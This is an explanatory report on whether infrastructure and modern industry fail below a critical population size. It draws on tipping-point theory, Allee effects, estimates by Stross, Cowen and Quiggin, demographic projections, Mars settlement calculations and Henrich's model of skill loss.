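# Is there a critical population size below which infrastructure fails?

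## What a critical population size would mean

A critical population size is the number of people below which a society can no longer maintain a given skill, service or system. The idea comes up most often for infrastructure, including water and sewer networks, power grids, roads, hospitals, and the factories and training that supply them with parts and staff. It is not obvious whether infrastructure stops working at a particular population size above zero, or how it would decline as the population fell toward that size.

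A shrinking town could lose its services gradually or in a cascade, a failure that spreads because other parts depend on the part that failed. In a gradual decline, a town that loses half its people ends up with roughly half its services. It has one school instead of two, fewer buses and a smaller hospital, but what remains works. In a cascade, the town gets by with little visible change until the water plant loses its last qualified operator. The hospital cannot run without water, so the doctors leave, and most of the remaining families follow them.

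People ask the question for different reasons. Birth rates in many countries are too low to replace the population, so planners there expect decades of decline. Researchers who study global catastrophes want to know whether the survivors of a war or a pandemic could keep industry going. Designers of space settlements want to know how many settlers could manage without shipments from Earth. An answer for a slowly shrinking town with neighbours may not apply to survivors of a catastrophe or settlers on Mars.

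### Steep curves, tipping points and collapse

A threshold is a level at which a system starts to behave differently. It can be sharp and still fairly harmless if the change is easy to reverse. Suppose a rule closes any school with fewer than twenty pupils and reopens it when the number returns to twenty. The loss of one child can then close a school, but only until another child arrives.

A tipping point is a level at which a small further change sets off a large one that feeds on itself. Social scientists have used the phrase since the 1950s, when Morton Grodzins applied it to racial segregation in neighbourhoods, and its meaning has since broadened. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) counted 23 distinct features in scholars' definitions. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira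 and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence, meaning that the system does not drift back by itself. Smartphones fail this test because, although each new user made the phones more useful to others and people got locked in, there was no sharp threshold.

What separates a steep curve from a tipping point is a quantity that Abrams and colleagues call the loop gain, *g*. It is the size of the next round of change divided by the size of the current one:

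Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t)

Suppose a factory closure causes 100 people to leave a town. Shops and classes close as a result, which drives out 50 more people, then another 25, and so on. Here the gain *g* is 0.5, and the losses stop after a total of 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200 departures. If *g* is 0.9, the same closure leads 1,000 people to leave. That would feel like a collapse to residents, but the losses still die out. If *g* is 1 or above, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the losses continue until something else intervenes. A town might have a gain of 0.9 at 20,000 people and 1.1 at 5,000, in which case the tipping point is the population at which the gain passes 1. It would be hard to tell these two gains apart from a few years of census figures, because ordinary noise could hide the difference between losses of 100, 90, 81 and losses of 100, 110, 121.

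*Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) describes a mathematical result that Soulé proved in full in 2003. In a broad class of models, a model can settle into more than one state under identical conditions only if it contains a positive feedback loop, a closed chain of effects that amplifies a disturbance. Having such a loop does not guarantee more than one state. Anyone who claims that a society has a point of no return therefore needs to identify the loop. "Fewer people, less money" is incomplete because it does not explain how having less money would reduce the population further.

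Hysteresis means that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. A lake that fertiliser run-off has turned murky usually clears only after the inflow drops far below the level that first clouded it. A town would show hysteresis if its engineers left when the population fell to 9,000 and did not return when it climbed back to 9,000. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that proving hysteresis takes an experiment that tips a system and then recovers it, which is impossible or unethical for most real systems. Models cannot replace the experiment, because they contain only the processes that somebody chose to include.

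Collapse is a loss of function that is large, fast relative to the change that caused it, and hard to reverse. The economist Robin Hanson defines it more narrowly, as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption, while Joseph Tainter and Jared Diamond put more weight on lost social complexity. *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse* (Cumming and Peterson, 2017) proposes measurable criteria. A system must lose its identity, meaning the key parts and relationships that define it, within about a human generation, or 25 years, and the losses must be substantial and last longer than a generation. The paper's list of events that people have labelled collapses includes Detroit, whose population fell from about 2 million in 1950 to about 700,000 in 2013. That decline took 63 years, far longer than the 25-year limit, so it was not a collapse on these criteria.

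The other outcome is scaling back, in which services and networks shrink roughly in step with population and what remains still works. This can happen to whole states. Cumming and Peterson mention the proposal that Byzantium avoided collapse by simplifying itself.

### The Allee effect

A simple example comes from biology. In the 1930s the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee found that goldfish survived better when there were more of them in the tank. The usual theory predicted the opposite, since fewer animals means more food for each. *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family of Allee Effects* (Fadai and Simpson, 2020) takes as its baseline the standard logistic model, in which any population above zero, however small, grows towards the size its environment can support.

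Under an Allee effect individuals do worse as numbers fall, for instance because they cannot find mates or hunt as a group. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, separates two strengths. A weak effect slows growth at low numbers but leaves it positive. A strong effect turns growth negative below a critical size, the Allee threshold. A common equation for the strong effect is

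dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

where *N* is the population, *K* the size the environment can support, *A* the Allee threshold, and *r* a constant that sets the pace. Take *A* = 50 and *K* = 500. A population of 60 makes the first bracket 0.2 and the second 0.88, so growth per head is 0.176*r*, and the population recovers to 500. A population of 40 makes them −0.2 and 0.92. Growth per head is −0.184*r*, and the population dies out. Zero and 500 are both stable, and the threshold between them is unstable, as *Allee dynamics* (2017) sets out for the general case. *Double Allee effect induced extinction and bifurcation in a discrete predator-prey model* (2024) gives a close variant with (x − m) in place of the first bracket. When m is zero or negative the threshold vanishes, and the effect is merely weak.

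The value of *r* affects only how fast the population changes, so the threshold stays at 50. With *r* at 0.1 a year, the population of 60 takes about 23 years to reach 450, and the population of 40 takes about 54 years to fall to one animal. A population of 49 takes about 82 years to fall that far, and loses less than a tenth of an animal in the first year. Its extinction is certain from the start, but for a long time its size barely changes. Cases like this are one reason for the interest in early warning signals, which are statistical patterns such as slower recovery from shocks.

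The same equation gives an example of hysteresis. If hunters kill 20% of the animals each year, the population can hold steady at 300, but the threshold rises from 50 to 250. At 21%, growth can't keep up with hunting at any population size, so the population declines towards zero. If the hunters return to 20% when 200 animals are left, the decline continues, because 200 is below the threshold of 250. The population can recover from 200 only if the rate falls below 18%, and once fewer than 50 animals remain, even a total ban can't save it.

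Mathematicians would call the 250 animals a threshold and the critical hunting rate of 20.25% a tipping point, though Rocha and colleagues note that people often use the words interchangeably. The distinction matters for infrastructure. The population collapses in the Allee case, but for a water network it is usually the outside pressure, like hunting, and the network is what fails. When people move away because the network failed, population is both a pressure on the network and part of what collapses.

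In the equation, a population of 60 always recovers, but a run of bad luck could wipe out a real population of that size. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) describes work by Dennis showing that, once a model includes chance, the probability of extinction depends strongly on the starting size when that size is near the critical one. A few animals more or fewer change the odds, so no single number determines whether a population survives.

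In *ASCENT*, a computer simulation of individual animals on the island of Príncipe, populations that started below roughly 300 consistently died out, although the programmers had set no such limit. The threshold resulted from mating chances, the layout of the island and survival rates. It is unclear how far this applies to human societies. A honeybee colony is more like a town because it divides labour, but the model in *How Hives Collapse* gives mixed results. In one of its three cases, a hive below a critical size loses bees faster than it replaces them. In another, small hives grow slowly but have no critical size. So even within one model of one species, whether a critical size exists can depend on conditions. There is also less field evidence than theory. According to *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, biologists have documented Allee effects very poorly,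 mainly because organisms at low density are hard to find, which makes their success hard to measure.

Conservation biologists use a related idea, the minimum viable population, which is the smallest population with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time, such as a 95% chance of lasting 1,000 years. They estimate it by simulating many futures that include random births and deaths, bad years, natural disasters and the loss of genetic variety. When Traill, Bradshaw and Brook pooled thirty years of published estimates in 2007, the median for vertebrates was 4,169 individuals. Any such estimate depends on the chosen odds and time span, so it marks an acceptable level of risk, and the chance of survival need not change abruptly at that size. It also concerns only the survival of a species, and a few thousand people could survive for a very long time without being able to manufacture goods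 such as light bulbs.

### Residents, skilled workers, users and connected people

"Population" can mean at least four things when the subject is infrastructure, and arguments often slide from one to another.

Residents are the people who live in a place, as counted in a census. Workers with a needed skill are usually a tiny fraction of them. Paying users are the households and firms that share the cost of the infrastructure. Connected people are everyone the place can reach by trade or communication, including those who make its pumps and train its engineers. These numbers can change independently. A seaside town may have 10,000 residents in winter and several times as many users in August. An ageing town can keep all its residents while its electricians retire. A blockade can cut the connected population from millions to thousands in a day while the number of residents stays the same.

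Infrastructure may have a threshold in one of these quantities and none in another. Suppose a water plant costs 2 million a year to run however many people use it, which economists call a fixed cost. With 4,000 paying households, each pays 500, and with 2,000, each pays 1,000. The cost per household rises more and more steeply as households leave, but there is no particular number of users below which the pumps stop. Now suppose the plant must also have a licensed operator present at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so if each operator works 40, the plant needs at least five, not counting cover for holidays and illness. This is a strict threshold in the number of skilled workers, not in population, since a town of 2,000 might have five operators while a city of 200,000 might not. If a neighbouring town can lend an operator, the plant needs fewer of its own.

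The population that matters for skills is the effective population, the people who take part in learning a skill or running a system. The supply of spare parts depends instead on the connected population, which includes the people a community can trade with. A thousand people cut off from the world need self-sufficiency, the ability to make everything they use without trade, but a thousand islanders with a weekly ferry do not.

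A figure such as "10,000 people" is incomplete on its own because other conditions can shift it. Abrams and colleagues give the example of the Amazon, whose tipping point people often put at 40% deforestation. Depending on temperature, rainfall and fire, the forest might survive 50% or collapse at 20%. A town's critical size, if it has one, presumably also depends on its wealth, its climate, and how far apart its houses are.

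### Four questions for the evidence

Evidence for a critical population size has to show that some function stops below a certain number of people, and identify which population that number counts. Small places are often also poor, remote and old, so a clinic in a village of 500 may be failing because of poverty or distance rather than size. The case for a threshold is stronger where there is a known mechanism, as with the five operators.

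A critical population size is not much help to a planner if it could lie anywhere between 2,000 and 20,000 people. Averages can hide sharp limits, because if a hundred towns each fail suddenly but at different sizes, a graph of their average will be smooth. A threshold predicted by a simple model may also be less abrupt in practice. Rocha and colleagues note that simple models of drylands and of forests turning to savanna jump from one state to another, but the change can become smooth when the same dynamics play out across space.

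Speed is a separate matter, as the population of 49 shows. "Abrupt" is relative to the system, and Abrams and colleagues point out that an ice sheet can collapse abruptly over millennia. The pace of the decline can also matter. They describe rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too fast for a system to adjust, though it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. A town that loses half its people over fifty years has time to close pipes and train successors, but a town that loses half in a year does not, so their critical sizes could be quite different.

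A power grid that goes down in a storm does not restart itself when the storm passes, so its failure counts as tipping by the test of persistence. But a crew usually has it running again within days. Whether such a failure is an inconvenience or a permanent loss depends on whether enough skilled and connected people are left to repair it.

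## Estimates of how many people modern industry needs

A town can hire a water engineer from elsewhere, and a country with no pump factory can import pumps, but the world as a whole has no outside source of workers or goods. The best-known estimates of how many people the world would need to keep making pumps, medicines, aircraft and computer chips range from about half a million to a billion. These are quick guesses that writers and economists posted on blogs.

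### Counting specialities

In his 2010 post *Insufficient Data*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross asked how many people it takes to maintain, though not necessarily extend, the current level of technology. He put the upper limit at a billion, roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, and he thought almost everyone else contributed little to advanced industry. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* and Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* quote the post at length.

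Stross put the lower limit at 100 million people, because modern industry consists of a great many specialities and each one needs its own experts and a steady supply of trainees. He guessed that civil aviation alone might need half a million people. In another of his examples, a niche with only 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year to keep going.

Replacing 20 of the 500 experts each year implies a working life of 25 years. If one in five trainees drops out, 25 people have to start each year. If the training takes four years, up to 100 students are in training at any time, and they might need ten teachers. A society therefore has to support about 600 people to keep 500 experts at work. The students and teachers are a modest addition, and the total depends much more on how many such niches there are.

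Stross didn't count the specialist niches in modern industry, so his lower limit of 100 million people amounts to a guess about how many there are. If half the population works, 100 million people include 50 million workers, enough to fill 100,000 niches of 500 workers each. If modern industry has only 10,000 such niches, 5 million experts would be enough, and the population could be much smaller than 100 million even after adding the people who grow the food and drive the buses.

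Some specialities can shrink when demand falls. Designing a jet engine takes about the same number of engineers whether airlines want a hundred engines or ten thousand, but inspecting engines takes fewer people if there are fewer engines. An inspection speciality could shrink from 500 experts to 50 and still train two a year. At five experts it would train one person every five years, which is probably too few to keep a school open. So each speciality may have its own critical size. If a declining society lost its specialities at different population sizes, the overall decline would look gradual.

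Stross thought it would be worse than that, because the specialities depend on one another. In his view, nobody can simplify a society that relies on thousands of specialists and just-in-time deliveries. Cars, phones and airliners have become safer and cheaper to run by becoming more complicated, and local mechanics can no longer fix much of what they used to. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, which no airliner's crew could do.

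Stross is surely right about the airliner. It is less clear why a smaller society couldn't go back to building simpler cars, though they would be less safe and burn more fuel, and engineers would have to relearn designs that factories dropped decades ago. Stross asked about keeping *current* technology, so a return to the cars of 1970 is a failure by his definition, but this report counts it as scaling back. A population slightly below his minimum would lose some technology, but he doesn't show that it would lose the rest.

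The difficulty of relearning lost skills depends on whether written instructions can replace a living teacher. Commenters debated this under Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), named for the island where people are said to have lost complex tools after the sea cut them off. One argued that a community with a working store of information could re-establish any skill it needed. Another reported that most of Stross's readers disagreed, because technical documents leave out subtleties that only an expert can pass on.

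### A world of one billion, slightly poorer

In the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that if the world had one billion people, mostly from the richer countries, they would be about 15 per cent poorer than they are now. He called this a seat-of-the-pants estimate. The loss would be small by historical standards, since growth of 2 per cent a year in income per head would make it up in about eight years.

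The loss in Cowen's scenario comes mainly from trade. Very poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports, and a larger market lets more firms specialise. Cowen assumed that a country like Nigeria would remain a country with five million very poor people, rather than become open land that rich countries settle and mine. Poor countries would then have tiny economies and find it harder to cover their fixed costs. If the world shrank but kept its present mix of rich and poor, he thought it would need far more than a billion people to stay within 15 per cent of today's living standards.

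An average of this kind doesn't show which goods would disappear. Doug Muir tried to identify them in a comment on Chris Armstrong's *What if there were far fewer people?* (2024). He saw no problem at half or a quarter of today's population, but thought that some products would start to vanish below a couple of billion people. He thought a comfortable modern standard of living would need at least several hundred million people, and that at about 80 million there would be no iPhones or Airbus jets because too few customers would remain to pay for them.

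His argument concerns paying users, whereas Stross's concerns skilled workers. Suppose a new phone and the factory for its chips cost 10 billion dollars before the first sale. That is 10 dollars each for a billion buyers, 100 dollars each for 100 million, and 1,000 dollars each for 10 million. The price rises smoothly as the number of buyers falls, but at some point most people keep their old phones, which leaves fewer buyers and raises the price again. This feedback loop could end a product quite suddenly, but the damage would normally stop there unless other industries needed the same chips.

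Muir also thought that ten million people spread across the planet would mostly live at an Iron Age level. He gave no calculation, and his conclusion may depend mostly on the people being so spread out. If they all lived in one region, they could share a power grid and a university, which they could not do from scattered villages.

### The rich countries before 1980

John Quiggin (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, instead looked for a population that had already sustained modern industry. His main example is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries in western Europe and North America that Japan and Australia later joined. In the second half of the twentieth century, its members did most of the world's manufacturing and research. Their combined population did not reach one billion until 1980.

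Quiggin concluded that the minimum is at most a billion. If a billion people have kept modern industry going, the minimum can't be higher than that, but it could be 500 million or 5 million. No group of 100 million people has ever had to run a complete modern economy alone, so Stross's lower figure has never been tested directly.

Even the upper bound is incomplete, because the OECD countries were not self-sufficient. Quiggin made an exception for raw materials, but it is a large one. In 1973 Japan and most of western Europe imported nearly all their oil, and when Arab producers cut their exports that autumn, the price roughly quadrupled within months. The rich countries also depended on imported metals and tropical rubber.

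Oil fields and mines employ few workers for the value of what they produce, as Quiggin pointed out. Counting the workers who supplied the OECD's imported oil and minerals, and the people who feed and house them, would therefore raise the total only somewhat. A world of one billion could presumably send its own crews to the oil fields. The OECD is thus a reasonable guide to numbers even though its territory was not self-sufficient, and its example shows that roughly a billion people could run the industry of the 1970s. Today's most advanced chips and phones came later, and Quiggin accepted that the minimum might rise as technology became more complex.

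His second example is the United States today. He took its population as 400 million and trade as about 20 per cent of its output, and inferred that about 100 million people elsewhere produce what Americans import. He added another 100 million to supply those workers, for a total of 600 million. The US population is actually about 340 million, so the same proportions give a total of 340 + 85 + 85 = 510 million.

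Another correction raises the estimate. Shares of output measure money, and many imports come from low-wage countries, where a dollar's worth of goods takes more hours of work. If the average foreign worker produced a third as much per hour as an American, the 85 million would become 255 million, and the total would be 850 million. The money value of imports is also a poor measure of how much a country would miss them, since a factory can stop for lack of one cheap part. The OECD is the better argument, because it doesn't depend on guessing how many foreign workers it takes to produce each dollar of imports.

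### When the population might get that low

Birth rates could bring the world down to these numbers without any disaster. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, followed the United Nations' central projection to 2100 and then extended it. They tracked each age group in 236 countries and territories in steps of five years, let every country's fertility move towards the same level, and let life expectancy rise to 100. Once that level settles below about 2.05 children per woman, each generation is smaller than the last by a constant proportion. For a fertility rate *F* and generations of 30 years, the time the population takes to halve is roughly

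30 × ln 2 / ln(2.05/*F*)

For *F* = 1.66, the US rate in 2020, this gives 99 years. For East Asia's 1.2 it gives 39.

The detailed projections agree closely. *With a Whimper*, by Geruso and Spears, lists the years in which annual births would fall below 20 million and then below 10 million, and the gap between those years is the halving time. The last column multiplies the halving time by 3.3, the number of halvings it takes to go from one billion people to 100 million.

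| Children per woman in the long run | Where this is normal now | Births below 20 million a year | Births below 10 million a year | Halving time | Time from one billion people to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2495 | 2660 | 165 years | about 550 years |
| 1.66 | United States | 2345 | 2445 | 100 years | about 330 years |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2275 | 2345 | 70 years | about 230 years |
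| 1.2 | East Asia | 2240 | 2280 | 40 years | about 130 years |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2235 | 2270 | 35 years | about 115 years |

Quiggin used figures from Spears in which the population halves every century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400. He wrote that it would take nearly a millennium to fall to Stross's 100 million, but on his own assumptions it would take roughly 700 years, until about 2730. It would happen much sooner at East Asia's present fertility. In that case, Spears and colleagues put the population at one billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380, and another 2.3 halvings at the same rate would bring it to 100 million by about 2470.

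Even the fastest of these declines is slow compared with a working life. Of Stross's 500 experts, 20 retire each year. If the population halves every 40 years, the niche needs to shrink by about nine people a year, which it can do without layoffs by training 11 recruits instead of 20. But training schools would lose almost half their students right away, so they may reach their critical size long before the professions do.

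A shrinking population also ages. Spears and colleagues project that at 1.2 children per woman, there would eventually be 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times the ratio in Japan in 2019. A population of 100 million would then have fewer than 40 million people of working age. Stross's minimum is a number of workers, so an ageing society would reach it at a larger total population. Longer working lives would offset some of this, and with a life expectancy of 100, people would probably retire later than 65.

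Geruso and Spears suggest 10 million births a year as a point at which economic and technological complexity might run into trouble, though they call the figure arbitrary. A stable population with that many births and a life expectancy of 100 would number one billion, the same as Stross's upper limit. They expect trouble because a smaller population can specialise less, has fewer new ideas, and has fewer taxpayers to share fixed costs. They illustrate the last reason with a society that must pay to deflect an asteroid, where a 0.1 per cent tax on ten billion people would raise more than a 50 per cent tax on ten million equally rich people.

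These are good reasons to expect a less populous world to be poorer per person, as most growth economists do. They don't imply a threshold, because each effect gets steadily stronger as population falls. Geruso and Spears say only that a much smaller population might or might not be able to sustain a complex economy.

Whether the decline would reverse is uncertain. Among cohorts of women born since 1950, average lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records and have not returned to 2 in any of them. If the world returned to replacement fertility, the population would settle at whatever size it had reached by then. Spears and colleagues estimate about 8 billion if the recovery starts in 2125, but perhaps only 2 to 4 billion if it starts in 2175. Returning to the earlier size would require a long period of larger families. The projections show what would follow from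 given birth rates, and Spears and colleagues stress that no formal method can predict how people would behave once the population had become small.

### Survival on Mars

Estimates for space settlements are far lower. The best-known is Salotti's (2020) calculation, in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, that 110 people could survive on Mars without help from Earth.

His method compares the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers have. He listed the necessary activities, from growing food to making metal and raising children, and estimated how long each would take a person living alone. Then he divided each figure by a sharing factor, *n* to the power α, where *n* is the number of settlers and α measures how easily people can share the work. Air supply has an α of 0.7. One person would spend 380 hours on it in a Martian year, but in a group of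 100 the sharing factor is 25, so each person would spend about 15 hours. Farming has an α of only 0.3, because more people eat more food, so in the same group its 940 hours fall only to about 235 per person. A lone settler would need roughly 59,000 hours of work in a year that has 16,487 hours, but as the group grows, the work per person falls until it fits in the time available.

Salotti's figure of 110 settlers is uncertain. He put the available working time at 31.25 per cent of all hours, or about 5,150 per person in a Martian year. But the hours in his own tables add up to about 6,800 per person for a group of 110, and the work required matches the time available only at about 250 settlers. The 31.25 per cent also seems to be a mistake, because Salotti allowed 10 hours a day for sleep, meals and washing, then counted those 10 hours as working time instead of the other 14. With 14 hours,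 the minimum is a little above 90. He called his result a rough estimate, and a minimum between 90 and 250 is still very small.

The workload would rise only gradually below the minimum. By the same tables, each person in a group of 95 would have to work only about 5 per cent longer than each person in a group of 110. The minimum is the point at which Salotti decided that people had no more hours to give.

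These settlers would not have modern industry in Stross's sense. Salotti assumed they could manage without computers or robots, and he expected a modern society to emerge only after centuries. They would make iron, glass, ceramics, clothes, simple vehicles, solar cells and space suits. Even this list may be too ambitious for so few people. Stross, in the extract in Equitable Growth, estimated that designing and building a space suit takes hundreds of people, if not thousands. He thought a self-sufficient Mars colony would need 100 million.

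Other space estimates leave out industry and, like the minimum viable population in biology, measure only whether a group can go on having children. Marin and Beluffi simulated a ship's crew on a journey lasting many generations and found that a starting group of more than 98 could avoid dying out from inbreeding, infertility and accidents. *Mars Colonization*, a 2018 review, cites Impey's minimum of 5,000 people for a colony to survive in the long term.

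### What machines would change

Muir and Cowen wrote about economies that work more or less as today's do. Brett, a commenter replying to Quiggin, bet that with the right automation and small-scale factories, 500,000 to a million people could support a self-sufficient advanced civilisation. He accepted that a billion people would be enough, but considered even 100 million too high an estimate of the number needed. Some goods would be expensive, and almost everything would have to economise on labour. Iceland is prosperous with fewer than half a million people, but it buys its aircraft, cars and computers from abroad, which a self-sufficient society could not do.

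He offered no calculation. For him to be right, robots must save more work than it takes to build, repair and replace them, including the work of making their chips and motors and the machines that make those. Salotti raised this question for Mars, where he noted that computers, robots and vehicles last only about ten years, and he left open whether they would save more time than they take up. Suppose an industry of 100,000 people makes all the robots and their parts. In a population of 100 million, that is a tiny share of the workforce. In a population of half a million, it would take up perhaps 40 per cent of the workers, and the robots would have to save a great deal of labour to make up for that. Automation that also builds and repairs itself would remove most of this burden, and the minimum population could then become very small.

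Geruso and Spears accept that such technology might arrive, and they mention artificial wombs and non-human intelligences among the things that could make depopulation harmless. But they think depopulation could happen first, because inventing these machines takes scientists and engineers, whose numbers would be falling. Even at East Asian birth rates, however, a billion people are still projected for 2340, which leaves a few centuries for the inventions.

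### If most people died suddenly

A catastrophe could reduce the population to the same sizes within months. In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez examined whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction. She defined collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, producing little or nothing for more than six months.

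In her mildest case, half of humanity dies, with no damage to infrastructure and no change in the climate. She expected at least some regions to keep their critical systems running, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed that a failure everywhere was extremely unlikely. A few disagreed, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding after a catastrophe. They pointed out that modern supply chains are efficient but have little slack. One expert told her of a hypothesis that the economy would collapse if 40 per cent of people died or stopped working, but she could find no written source for it. The hypothesis is about the size of the shock, not the number of survivors. If 40 per cent of today's population died, nearly 5 billion people would remain, several times any estimate of the minimum. If the hypothesis is true, a sudden loss can break industry at population sizes that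 would be ample after a slow decline. Real pandemics have been far milder, and the worker shortages they caused give only limited evidence on this.

Rodriguez's second case leaves 800 million people alive after a nuclear war that wrecks infrastructure and cools the climate. That is eight times Stross's lower limit and not far below the OECD's population in 1980. Rodriguez expected the survivors to live on leftover food and then on fishing and traditional farming, and she thought their numbers might fall to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. They would start with roughly as many people as an industrial economy needs, but their effective population would be too small because they would be scattered, hungry and not trading with each other.

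In the third case 99.99 per cent of people die, leaving 800,000 survivors. Rodriguez still thought extinction fairly unlikely, because she estimated that genetic diversity requires only 100 to 1,000 people and she assumed the survivors would be spread over many places. If they formed 800 separate groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99 to the power 800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a worldwide winter would threaten them all at once. She estimated that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

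The number of people needed to keep the species going may be thousands of times smaller than the number needed to keep industry going. Populations in the wide range between the two would survive as farmers. Rodriguez argued that they could relearn the necessary skills from books and from one another while stores of food and fuel lasted. To test this, she looked up the knowledge that stranded explorers had died for lack of, and found almost all of it in a popular survival handbook. This suggests that books could help people find food in the wild, but a manual for a chip factory would be much less useful to people who had never worked in one and had no suppliers.

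Rebuilding industry would also depend on whether the population grew again. If women had four children who survived to adulthood, a population of one billion would double every generation and reach eight billion in about 90 years. If it grew at 0.1 per cent a year, roughly the pace of the late Middle Ages, this would take about 2,000 years. Survivors from countries where small families are normal might not want four children, and if they rebuilt industry quickly, the schools and jobs that came with it would give them less reason to. The population could then level off well below its old size, with the easiest coal and oil already gone. A society that fell back to farming would probably have larger families and grow, but nobody alive would have seen a working factory by the time the population was big enough for industry.

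## Models of skills lost in small populations

Stross's estimate depends on how many experts a speciality needs to keep going, which he could only guess. Six years before his post, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich had published a formula for a closely related number in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). It gives the number of learners below which a skill gets worse from one generation to the next. Henrich wanted to explain the reported loss of tools in Tasmania, which some archaeologists dispute, but the formula would apply to any skill people learn by copying others.

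### Henrich's formula

Suppose that everyone in a society makes fishing nets and has a score for skill. Young people all learn from the best net-maker of the older generation. Nets are hard to make, so most learners end up worse than their teacher, but through luck or experiment a few end up better. The next generation learns from the best of these learners. In a large society, somebody usually matches the old teacher, but in a small one often nobody does, and the next generation learns from a less skilled teacher.

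Henrich assumed that the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, often used for extreme events such as floods. If the most common score is *a* and the spread is β, the average score is *a* + 0.577β. Among *N* people, the expected best score is *a* + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so the best person is expected to score β ln *N* above the average. With β = 1, that gap is 4.6 points for 100 people, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000.

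Each learner's score is a random draw from a curve of the same shape, whose most common value is α points below the teacher's score. So α is the typical loss in copying. The average loss is a little smaller, α − 0.577β, because a few learners do very well. To find how the average skill changes in a generation, take the teacher's lead over the old average and subtract the average loss:

change in average skill = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

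The change is zero at the critical number of learners, *N**:

*N** = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Henrich compared a simple skill, with α/β = 7, and a complex one, with α/β = 9. About one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher at the simple skill, and about one in 8,100 at the complex one. With β = 1, the formula gives these changes per generation:

| Learners | Simple skill (α = 7) | Complex skill (α = 9) |
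|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 616 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 4,550 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |

The simple skill needs about 616 learners to avoid declining, and the complex one needs about 4,550. Henrich described the complex skill as improving slowly at 4,000 learners, but by his formula it declines slowly. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that simulates the process with random draws, found thresholds of about 639 and 4,806.

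These numbers count only learners, so the total populations are larger. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, halved it because men and women did different work, left out children and older people, and arrived at 800 learners. At the same ratio, 4,550 learners would mean about 23,000 residents. Contact with other groups lowers the number needed, because people can learn from outsiders. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulates camps over the past 120,000 years. The camps kept their useful skills through bad periods as long as they picked up skills from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them.

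The threshold is also very sensitive to the ratio α/β. Raising the ratio by one multiplies the critical number by 2.7, so a ratio of 10 gives about 12,400 learners and a ratio of 19 gives 100 million, which is also Stross's lower limit. The formula can therefore give almost any figure until somebody measures the ratio for a real skill. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, describes one attempt, in which Bell estimated α and β from women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique. The results suggested that the skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough.

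### Slow decline, one skill at a time

The threshold is exact, but a population just below it loses skill slowly. The change in skill per generation equals β ln(*N*/*N**), which is close to zero near *N**. A population 10 per cent below the threshold loses about 0.1 points a generation, and a population at half the threshold loses 0.7. If nets become useless once the average skill has dropped by 5 points, the complex skill takes 39 generations, or nearly a thousand years, to fall that far with 4,000 learners. With 1,000 learners it takes just over three generations, or about 80 years.

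Each skill also has its own threshold. If a society shrinks from 10,000 learners to 1,000, its complex skill starts to decline while its simple skill keeps improving. As with Stross's specialities, the overall decline would look gradual.

Under the formula, a skill either improves forever or gets worse forever, as Mesoudi points out in *Demography and cultural gain / loss*. He suggests making α grow with the level of skill, since better techniques are harder to learn. Skill then rises until copying losses cancel the gains. The level at which it settles increases only with the logarithm of population size. Halving the number of learners lowers the sustainable α by about 0.7β, whether the number falls from 10 million to 5 million or from 1,000 to 500. This version has no critical size for technology as a whole, and a shrinking population settles at a lower level of technology.

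The decline is reversible in both versions, because the change in skill depends only on the current number of learners and the current level of skill. If the society with 1,000 learners grew to 10,000 after losing 5 points of its complex skill, it would regain them in about six generations, twice as long as it took to lose them.

With real tools, losing one skill may do more damage than the formula predicts. Henrich and colleagues give the example of a bow. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows stop working, and their knowledge of arrow shafts and feathers becomes useless as well. A gradual loss of skill could then end in the sudden loss of a tool, and later population growth would not bring it back unless somebody reinvented the string. The formula leaves out this kind of cascade because it treats each skill as a single score.

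### Copying parents or the majority

The learners in Henrich's model all learn from the most skilled person in their society. He accepted that this was unrealistic, but thought it made his case harder to prove. If a skill decays even when everyone has the best possible teacher, it should decay faster when they have worse ones. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, agreed that this was the right assumption for explaining a loss. But a society whose learners choose teachers badly may lose skills for reasons unrelated to its size.

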